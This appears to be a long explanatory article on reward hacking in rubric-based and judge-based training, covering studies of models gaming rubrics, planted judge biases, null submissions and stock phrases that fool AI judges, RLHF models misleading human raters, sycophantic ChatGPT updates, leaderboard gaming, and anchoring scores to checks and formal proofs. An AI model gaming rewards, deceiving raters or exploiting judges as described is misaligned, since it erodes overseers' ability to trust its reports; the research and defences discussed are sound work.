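Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare the final model from the strong medical run with the untrained model on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without one. The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

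| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The untrained model also did better in the other three runs. The strong verifier reduced the loss in overall quality by more than half in both subjects but did not eliminate it.

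The rubric-free comparison isn't entirely neutral, because the judges were instructed to rank an answer that lists many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it favors the untrained model's shorter answers, and no physicians compared the two sets. Still, all three judges agreed that completeness had improved and every other quality had declined.

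An imbalance in the rubrics probably explains this. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 rubric items by what they ask the judge to check. Items that reward an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, and items about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of items satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. Safety disclaimers gained the most, rising from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the safety rating fell slightly.

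The answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different stages of training. They found that answers satisfying more of the "contain this" items were longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones. The proportion of false claims was almost unrelated to how many of these items an answer satisfied. This suggests that the answers contained more errors because they were longer, not because each claim was more likely to be false.

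This evidence is correlational, and with one training run per setup it can't show how much the results would vary by chance. Testing the explanation directly would require retraining the model with more weight on faults. Gunjal and colleagues ran a small experiment of this sort in 2025, and models trained with their rubrics scored 37.2% on HealthBench whether or not the rubrics included items about faults. They suggest that a model writing a rubric can't easily guess which mistakes another model will make. HealthBench may also have been a poor test for a benefit, since about three quarters of the weight in its own rubrics is for things an answer should include. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes much of the problem to adding up the points, which lets many minor items make up for one serious failure.

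### Can better rubrics delay the decline?

Zhang and colleagues calculated that errors in scoring the best answers do the most damage, so they tried to make rubrics more accurate there. GPT-4.1 first writes a rubric from the question alone. The rubric is then used to score a pool of answers from stronger models, and GPT-4.1 compares the top two and adds or rewrites criteria to capture how they differ. Repeating this makes the rubric more demanding. In one medical case, two excellent answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and only one answer met it.

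The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base against each version of the rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model. On medical questions, the model trained on the first-draft rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons, less than the 25.8% it won when trained to imitate the stronger models' answers. Refining the rubrics with one pair of good answers raised the win rate to 22.4%, with one pair of excellent answers to 26.5%, and with four varied pairs of excellent answers to 34.4%. The HealthBench score rose from 0.30 to 0.35, which matters because physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, whereas GPT-4.1 wrote the ones used in training.

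In longer runs, models trained on the first-draft rubrics peaked early and then declined rapidly. The refined rubrics delayed the decline until late in training but did not prevent it. Even the most refined rubrics were still far from perfect at choosing between two strong answers, which was their intended task. Their choices matched GPT-4.1's preference 48% of the time, compared with 40% for the first drafts, with ties counted as wrong.

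Refinement also did little to correct the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. Only 6.6% of the changes to the medical rubrics added penalties or prohibitions, and these came more often from comparisons of good answers than of excellent ones. Excellent answers have fewer obvious faults for the rubric writer to prohibit.

### Hiding part of the rubric

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave the rubrics unchanged but randomly ignore some of each rubric's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, at each training step and compute the reward from the rest. They score all 16 answers to a question on the same reduced rubric so that the scores are comparable. Final evaluation uses the full rubric.

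Randomly ignoring criteria changes how steady the reward is, but not what the model is rewarded for on average. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 4 on four one-point criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being ignored, both leads average 2 points, but the first is always either 0 or 4, while the second is usually between 1 and 3. Training should therefore reinforce a broad improvement more steadily than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

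They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Without dropout, the largest model's gold score on hard HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak. If the gold judge were only stricter, its scores would have been lower throughout, but they would not have fallen as GPT-4o-mini's rose. Late in training, the science answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

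Ignoring half the criteria raised the largest model's average gold score between steps 400 and 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The gains were largest on criteria that require thinking about the particular question, such as comparing alternatives. Ignoring 60% did slightly worse than ignoring none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

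Dropout had little effect on a run's best score. In science, the largest model peaked at 67.5% without dropout and 69.8% with it, and even with dropout it then lost about 16 points. A developer who could tell when a run had peaked would gain more from stopping there than from using dropout. Dropout is more useful when the developer can't tell, since it needs no extra judge.

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria overlap and each has a 50% chance of being ignored, all three are ignored together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and ignores the whole group at once. In their main comparison, this improved the gold score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

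Differences of that size may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeated only one setup, the 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions. Ordinary dropout scored 26.2% in the first run and 23.1% in the second, compared with 23.2% for no dropout. Block Dropout scored 25.1% and 25.9%, which was lower than ordinary dropout in the first run and higher in the second. Unlike the two-point gain in medicine, the seven-point gain in science is much larger than this variation.

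### Rewriting the rubric

Other systems change the rubric during training. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps a fixed set of core criteria and revises a second set. The model that makes the revisions also records lessons, for example that a criterion for wit encourages sarcasm and should be tighter. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes related approaches, including one that updates rubrics alongside the model for long-form tasks and Rubric-ARM, which trains the rubric writer and the judge together.

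*RubricArmor* (2026) objects that such rubrics adapt only to behavior the model has already shown, so a fault may earn rewards for some time before the rubric penalizes it. It instead simulates the gaming before training starts and repairs the rubric to penalize the faults that turn up. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) also tests rubrics in advance, using questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. An honest reply has to admit that the evidence is insufficient, so a rubric that gives more points to a confident invention would train a model to be dishonest.

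### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once and nobody knows which one the model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test environment called CHERRL in which they add a bias themselves. The reward is

reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

where the clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge, and b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the answer by the answer itself. "Clean" means only that the score contains no planted bonus, since the ordinary judge may have biases of its own.

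Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its total reward kept climbing while the clean score stalled or fell. They counted gaming as starting at the step where the total reward and the clean score had clearly diverged and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

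Gaming started between step 68 and step 478, and the timing seems to depend on whether the feature already tended to appear in good answers. An odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any gaming had begun, measures this tendency. If 20% of successful answers and 30% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common in unsuccessful answers.

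| Task | Feature rewarded | Odds ratio | Gaming began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The pattern makes sense because training for quality also makes features that accompany good answers more common, so the model soon earns the bonus often. But six runs are too few to establish a rule, and the two without gaming aren't in the comparison. Wang, Hao and colleagues think the rewarded feature was too rare in those two for the model to find it in time. Once gaming began, it usually spread quickly. The exception was the format bonus, and Qwen3-4B could produce that format only 66% of the time even when asked to.

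Because the researchers added the bias themselves, they could compare the results with otherwise identical training without the bonus. Ordinary training raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it from 42.8 to 36.1. On IFBench, the self-praise model trained on VerInstruct scored 23.7, compared with 33.3 after ordinary training. But on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, the same model scored 10.5 against 8.5 after ordinary training, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have chosen the self-praise model.

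Wang, Hao and colleagues also used the known start of gaming in each run to test ways of detecting it. They built an agent that reads the training logs, compares early answers with late ones and searches for the point where a suspicious habit took hold. The agent had access to the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the clean scores or the planted feature. Its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference point in five of the six runs, and 82 steps late in the format run, where gaming developed gradually. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six cases, probably because an answer that praises its own quality looks harmless unless it is compared with earlier answers that didn't. All six runs contained gaming, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

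## How do AI judges and human raters get fooled?

In many evaluations, an AI judge or a person rates how good an answer is, or picks the better of two, without a rubric listing what to look for. These ratings are easy to collect and can reflect qualities that nobody thought to write down. But anything that improves the overall impression also raises the score, even if it doesn't make the answer better.

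### Empty answers that score well

AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark of 805 requests. A version of GPT-4 compares each of the tested model's answers with one from a reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model", which ignores the request and returns the same text every time. Texts containing self-praise or a request for a high mark won less than 1% of comparisons. They then wrote a text that imitated the layout of the judge's own instructions, which hid the end of the submission from the judge. This text won 76.8% after the benchmark's usual correction for length. An automated search for a better opening raised the score to 86.5%, while the best verified result from a genuine model was 57.5%.

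The benchmark's safeguards did not help. Evaluators often swap the order of the two answers because judges tend to prefer the first, but the null model's text was designed to win from either position. The length correction raised the null model's win rate, which was 76.9% without it, because the correction adjusts scores in favor of short answers and the text was short. A person reading the submissions would have noticed the trick immediately.

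A model can learn simpler tricks by itself during training, and known answers give little protection if the judge comparing responses to them is unreliable. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) were training a model on questions with known answers, using the open model Qwen2.5-72B to judge whether each response matched the reference answer. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the model had stopped solving problems and was writing only the kind of stock phrase that introduces a solution, which the judge kept marking as correct.

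Zhao and colleagues then tried ten responses with no content, including a blank space, on five sets of questions. The table shows how often several judges accepted these responses and how well each judge agreed with people on 500 ordinary ones, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
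| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o agreed with people almost equally well, yet one accepted more than four times as many empty responses as the other. Developers often choose a judge by its agreement with people on ordinary answers, which is a poor guide to how it will handle the odd answers that training may produce.

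*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, traces one such weakness to judges that solve the question themselves instead of assessing the given answer. A result from Zhao and colleagues fits this explanation. When they showed Qwen2.5-72B the response and the reference answer without the question, its acceptance rate on school arithmetic fell from 87.6% to zero. The rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on general reasoning questions, where judges often need to see the question. The survey adds that larger models are more prone to the problem. The Qwen models only partly fit this pattern. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions did worse than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, but so did some smaller ones.

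Zhao and colleagues trained the last judge in the table, Master-RM-7B, from Qwen2.5-7B, using 160,000 ordinary graded responses and 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples, since a judge trained on those alone accepted only 1.1% of the empty responses. The tests resembled the added opening sentences, so they don't show how the new judge would handle a different trick.

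### Biases in everyday judging

AI judges also have biases that affect how they score ordinary answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) measured the effect of length by asking the same GPT-4 model to be brief or thorough. Its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Correcting for length narrowed the range to 41.9% to 51.6%.

An AI judge's bias toward its own model family is harder to establish, because that family's answers may really be better. In the 2023 paper that introduced MT-Bench, another benchmark with an AI judge, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and an early Claude model gave its own answers one about 25 points higher. According to the paper, however, the data were too limited to prove a bias.

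It is less clear how much the newest judges share these faults. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, still lists self-preference, order effects and poor agreement with experts among the weaknesses of AI judges, but the studies it cites date from 2024 and 2025. Cheap older judges are still in use and still have problems. In the rubric dropout experiments, the scores GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising while a stronger judge's fell. The panel of stronger models that assessed rubric-trained medical answers usually preferred the untrained model's answers, which were shorter, but the panel's instructions favored brevity, so this doesn't show that strong judges resist favoring longer answers by default.

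### Persuading human raters

Human raters have more common sense than an AI judge that accepts a blank space, but they have little time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback teaches models to exploit that lack of time. They used two tasks with known answers so they could check the raters' judgments. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

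The researchers trained models with rewards meant to imitate human approval. For the reading task, they used one reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena and another trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training, earning more for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes per question, and the students had ten minutes per program.

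| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the second row, raters ended up less accurate than chance. Readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs, so the raters hadn't become lazier. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and some faulty ones passed every test the raters wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often.

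They presented this as a result of ordinary training, but *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, disputes that. In the reading task, the training code cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all. The model in training could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize one, so the model in training could learn little except how to sound convincing.

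Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general-preference reward with full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups with their corrections. They also found a milder version of the fault in the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off.

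The raters' errors still measure how well those outputs fooled people, but the critique undermines the claim that standard training produces such outputs. Wen and colleagues told their critics that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because human raters can't check everything either. That fairly describes someone with three minutes to check a long story, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained also lacked the story. The two sets of results are compatible if models learn to persuade mainly when correct answers are hard to produce and the reward can't detect them.

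In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was excessively agreeable. It flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On May 2, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

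Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because it measured approval, just as the new reward did. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has led production models to mislead people. They consider it importantly different from training on the judgments of paid annotators, which Wen and colleagues set out to study.

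### Competing for votes on a public leaderboard

Companies publicize their Chatbot Arena rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined about 2 million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Most of its authors worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the site. The paper identified 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in the first three months of 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for image understanding. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none.

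A company that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score gains in two ways, the first of which is luck. The Cohere team submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, from the company that runs the site, objects that the two scores are within each other's margin of error. That is true, but a company that can publish only the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise, by about 6 points on average in this case.

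LMArena estimates that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each give an advantage of about 11 points. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest score among 50 equally good models would be about 14 points too high. LMArena also says the advantage disappears as new votes arrive after release.

The second gain comes from real differences between versions, so collecting new votes doesn't remove it. The paper's simulated gain of 50 points from 20 versions depends on how much the versions are assumed to differ, and LMArena calls that assumption arbitrary. Elsewhere the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10 versions, which doesn't match. According to The Decoder, LMArena called optimizing for millions of people's preferences "a positive thing". LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help companies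 find their best model, but the version with the most votes is the best one only if votes reflect quality.

Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customized for human preference on LMArena, a site that ranks models by human votes. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the site's operators said that Meta should have made the customization clearer. They added the publicly available version separately and promised to tighten their rules.

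*The Leaderboard Illusion* also found that large companies received much more of the site's data, which they can use for training. OpenAI's models received about 20.4% and Google's 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. LMArena objected that an 8.8% figure for open models excluded open-weight ones, and said the correct share was 40.9%. The paper's figures for the two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so little disagreement remains on this point.

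The Cohere team trained a model on different data mixtures to test whether Arena data helps. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited. LMArena points out that an AI judge scores Arena-Hard, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would respond. The result is still evidence that a model can improve on one kind of test without becoming much better in general.

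The company, now called Arena, has since adopted some of the paper's five recommendations. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, compares with them as follows.

| Recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Shares results for unreleased models only with their developer |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Allows several, with no stated limit except the site's capacity |
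| Remove open and proprietary models at equal rates | Sets no such rule |
| Show models to voters according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually shows public models equally often, with some adjustments |
| List the models it removes | Keeps a public list |

Arena still shares conversations from private tests with the developers. But a developer that wants a score listed before its model's full release must confirm in writing that the tested version is the one it will release, which addresses the confusion over Llama 4. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that since September 2025 the site has marked scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive, and has removed votes from users with abnormal voting patterns.

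The changelog records two other biases among human voters. In 2026 Arena began to interrupt some ordinary chats with a comparison of two models. It found that voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with, and it now corrects for both. In June 2026 it added a leaderboard for agents that relies partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or correcting a mistake. One of the leaderboard's scores gave a model credit for fixing an error after a user pointed it out, so models that made more errors had more chances to earn credit. Arena changed the formula in September.

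### What the usual repairs leave behind

Arena's main defense against superficial appeal is style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe. Style control uses the preference formula given earlier, with a strength β for each model in place of a score for each answer, and adds the difference in length:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

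z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Here γ is the effect of length, estimated from the votes along with β. Suppose two models are equally strong, A's answers are always twice as long, and γ is 1. Then z is 1/3 and A wins about 58% of votes. An ordinary ranking would put A about 58 points ahead, while style control would put the models level. There are similar terms for headings, bold text and lists, but Li and colleagues found that length mattered most. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

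The correction treats padding the same as a long but useful explanation, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. It also adjusts only for features that someone has chosen to measure. LMArena later added a correction for emotional tone after noticing that newer models seemed more expressive. None of these corrections measures whether an answer is true, so they don't penalize a false answer that is short and plainly formatted.

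A panel of judges removes only the errors that its members don't share. If five judges each accept an empty answer 15% of the time and err independently, a majority will accept it less than 3% of the time. But if five independent judges are each wrong two thirds of the time, as Qwen2.5-72B was, the majority will be wrong about 79% of the time. Drawing the panel from different companies should also dilute any one judge's preference for models from its own family.

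Asking one judge repeatedly is even less useful. Zhao and colleagues had each judge write out its reasoning and give a verdict five times, then took the majority verdict. Qwen2.5-72B accepted fewer empty answers (50.9%, down from 66.8%), but Qwen2.5-7B accepted far more (40.4%, up from 12.6%). Voting alone can't cause so large a rise, so the written reasoning must have made the smaller judge easier to fool.

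Human raters don't necessarily grade better than AI judges. Dev and colleagues compared AI judges with expert grades on essays, biology answers and safety tests. On the tasks that non-experts also graded, their best AI judge did about as well as the non-experts, or better, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The human comparison was a small pilot, but it gives little reason to expect untrained people to grade more accurately than an AI judge.

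Experts can catch mistakes that other readers would miss, but Arena's expert leaderboard doesn't guarantee that its voters are experts. It uses the hardest prompts, about 5.5% of the total, selected by how specific they are and how much reasoning they require. It therefore relies on the people who ask such questions being able to judge the replies. Raters who know the subject also need enough time to check the answers. The students in the programming study knew the language and could run the code, but in ten minutes they could run only a few simple tests, which the trained model's faulty programs often passed.

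## How can an open-ended evaluation be tied to something checkable?

The few simple tests that the students ran on a program were reliable, but they covered too little of it. Anchoring means tying the score of an open-ended task, or the judge that gives it, to verifiable standards like those tests. In the earlier notation, a score S is the true quality Q plus an unobserved error E. A developer can replace part of the judge's work with a reliable check, which brings E close to zero for that part. Or the developer can keep the judge and estimate its average error from a sample of answers that experts have also graded.

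A check can apply to single criteria in a rubric, to a result that others have already published, to a mathematical argument, or to a prediction once the outcome is known. (Some developers also train judges on tasks with known answers, which ties the judge's training to ground truth but not its later verdicts.)

### Checking the criteria that can be checked

Suppose a model has to work out from a photograph of a station clock and a timetable when the next train leaves, and explain its reasoning. The departure time has one right answer, but the explanation can take many forms. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RLR³, a system for mixed tasks like this, where a model answers questions about images.

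Each criterion in an RLR³ rubric has a tag that determines how the system scores it. If a program can check the criterion, a language model extracts one value from the answer, such as a time, and the program compares it with the correct value. Otherwise, the same language model judges the answer itself and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A program checks about 61% of the criteria, and about 85% of the questions have at least one criterion of this kind.

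The extractor, a language model, must only copy a value from the answer being graded. A rubric writer could instead turn "the man wears a red hat and stands to the left of the bicycle" into a true-or-false question for the extractor and have a program compare its reply with "true", but the program would then be checking only the language model's opinion. Yu and colleagues discourage this by offering the rubric writer only the checks that suit each task, such as text matching for reading signs. They also hide the correct value from the extractor, which might otherwise copy that instead of the value in the answer.

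Adding up the points could still let minor items make up for a serious failure, as happened with the medical rubrics. RLR³ therefore sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more.

Training with RLR³ raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average on 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. Training that checked only the final answer raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4. The difference suggests that the extra criteria help, but it doesn't show how much the programs contributed. For both methods, Yu and colleagues reported the saved copy of the model that did best on those same benchmarks, so the trained models' scores are probably a little high.

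Yu and colleagues tested the programs more directly in a separate audit. They constructed 1,000 bad answers and counted how often their scoring model gave undeserved credit.

| Type of bad answer | Judge for every criterion | Programs where possible |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| Irrelevant | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| Wrong but plausible | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| Written to fool the scorer | 21.2% | 18.0% |

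The programs helped modestly, and with 250 answers of each type, some of the difference may be due to chance. On the answers written to fool the scorer, however, criteria checked by a program received undeserved credit 21.4% of the time, compared with 13.7% for criteria left to the judge. A program that compares two values doesn't make this kind of mistake, so the errors probably came from the extractor, which supplies those values.

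Yu and colleagues also note that RLR³ depends on leading AI models to write its rubrics. The criteria and their weights both come from those models, and no program checks either.

Somebody also has to list a rubric's criteria in advance, and faults are harder to list than merits. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the list by training a second model, the critic, to find a fault in each answer. When the first model, the writer, produces a biography, the critic picks out one claim that is probably false, and an outside validator checks it against Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the claim is false, the writer gets 1 if it is true, and the other model gets 0.

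Checking one claim can be enough because Wu and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it meets every criterion. If each criterion is marked 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the overall result equals the lowest mark. A perfect critic would always find a failed criterion if there was one, so the validator would never need to check the rest. A real critic only approximates this, but it keeps learning as the writer changes.

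On eight-sentence biographies, the method cut the average number of false claims from about 12 to 3 and raised the average number of true ones from 22.5 to 24.3. That made 88.9% of the claims true, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every claim during training and needed 5.7 times as many lookups. The difference in accuracy is small for a test on 50 people's biographies, so the reduction in lookups is the firmer result.

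The method fails without a reliable validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the share of a smaller model's claims that were true fell from 61.9% before training to 60.7%. Another test showed that a model can raise its accuracy score partly by making fewer claims. With a critic that did not learn, 82.5% of the smaller model's claims were true, compared with 81.7% with a learning critic. But its biographies averaged only 17.8 true claims, down from 19.6 before training, while the learning critic raised the average to 21.6.

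### Scoring against published results

Researchers can approach a scientific problem in many ways, but for some problems the result can be measured as a number, such as how accurately a method predicts a protein's structure. An evaluator can leave the choice of method open and compare that number with the best published result.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *NatureBench*, built 90 such tasks from papers in Nature-family journals. An AI agent gets the problem and the data but not the paper's method, and has four hours and no web search. A program then scores its solution, usually against hidden answers. Because the papers use 81 different main measures, *NatureBench* converts each result into a relative gap

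g = d × (m − m_pub) / |m_pub|

where m is the agent's result, m_pub is the published one, and d is 1 if higher is better and −1 if lower is better. If a paper reports a prediction error of 0.50 and the agent gets 0.45, then g = −1 × (−0.05)/0.50, or 0.10. The strongest agent in the June 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.7, at least matched the published result on 47.8% of tasks and beat it by more than 10% on 17.8%.

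The 10% margin is harder to reach on some measures than on others. If a measure cannot exceed 1, no agent can beat a published score above 0.91 by that much, however good its method. A large gap can also overstate how good an agent's method is. As *NatureBench* acknowledges, an agent may beat a paper on the one measure that counts by neglecting others that the paper's method had to balance.

The evaluation still needed an AI judge, even with ground truth. After each run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked for shortcuts, such as made-up output or answers recovered from the data. It rejected 13 GPT-5.5 submissions that had already received a score.

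Published results can also be hard to reproduce. The benchmark's makers gave two agents the original papers and asked them to follow the methods. One agent came within 5% of the published score, or beat it, on 30 tasks and the other did so on 21, with 16 tasks in common. On those 16, the results were very close to the published ones, which suggests that the reference scores are right. Both agents fell short of that mark on 55 other tasks. The paper attributes this to limits on time and computing power and to the agents' ability, but the published scores for those tasks have less support.

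*Benchmarking LLM Abilities on Postdoc-Level Natural Science Problems* (Avanesyan, Boldyrev and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 problems in particle physics, astrophysics and neuroscience. For each problem, the researchers ran two solutions themselves instead of relying on quoted numbers. One uses no knowledge of the field and sets a floor. The other reproduces a published method and serves as the expert reference. In a problem about measuring Higgs boson production, the floor is 0.400, the reference 0.687 and the best model's average 0.48. That average is 70% of the reference score, but it covers only 28% of the distance from the floor to the reference.

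Most of the scores combine several components. Avanesyan and colleagues limit each component to between 0 and 1 before combining them, so a model can't make up for failures elsewhere by driving one component to an extreme value. A stricter rule applies to two problems about inferring conditions on the Sun from its polarized light. Let R measure how well a solution recovers the physical conditions and F how well it reproduces the observed light. Part of the score is then

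√(R × F)

A solution with F = 1 and R = 0.04 fits the light perfectly but gets the physics almost entirely wrong. A plain average would give it 0.52, and this formula gives 0.2.

Hidden data can also expose errors that a judge reading the results would miss. In one of the neuroscience problems, a model has to recognize autism from brain scans. It might instead learn to recognize the hospital where each scan was made, and still do well on scans from familiar hospitals. The benchmark scores it on scans from hospitals it has not seen.

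The best model's average beat the expert reference on 7 of the 12 problems, so the reference is not an upper limit. The best model's result is partly due to luck, because it was the highest of eight models with three runs each. Individual runs beat the reference on nine problems. Avanesyan and colleagues have not yet tested whether experts who don't know the scores would rank the solutions in the same order as the scores do.

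This approach covers only a small part of science. *NatureBench* started with about 2,500 research articles, and only about 200 had a suitable machine-learning problem, public data and a measure that a program could compute without human judgment. It excluded theory, laboratory work and papers whose main advance was in speed, cost or ease of interpretation.

### Demanding a formal proof

A mathematician reading a long proof may overlook a gap, especially if the argument is well written. A proof checker such as Lean can verify a proof without relying on a reader to spot gaps. A person or an AI system writes the statement and the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel tests whether every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or results it has already accepted.

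A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even must first define "even", for instance as equal to 2k for some whole number k. If the two numbers are 2m and 2n, the author has to supply the new k, which is m + n, and show that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). The kernel accepts this last step because the rules of arithmetic allow it. If the author had supplied m × n instead, the kernel would reject the proof, however confidently the author explained it.

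If a proof assistant's kernel has no bug and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. This holds no matter who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed before it, so an AI system can't get a false proof accepted by submitting a million candidates. A judge that wrongly accepts one bad argument in a thousand would accept about a thousand out of a million bad arguments.

Suppose thousands of AI agents search for a proof that traffic-light software never shows green in two crossing directions at once, and Lean accepts one of their proofs. We can then know that the theorem is true without trusting the agents or following their reasoning.

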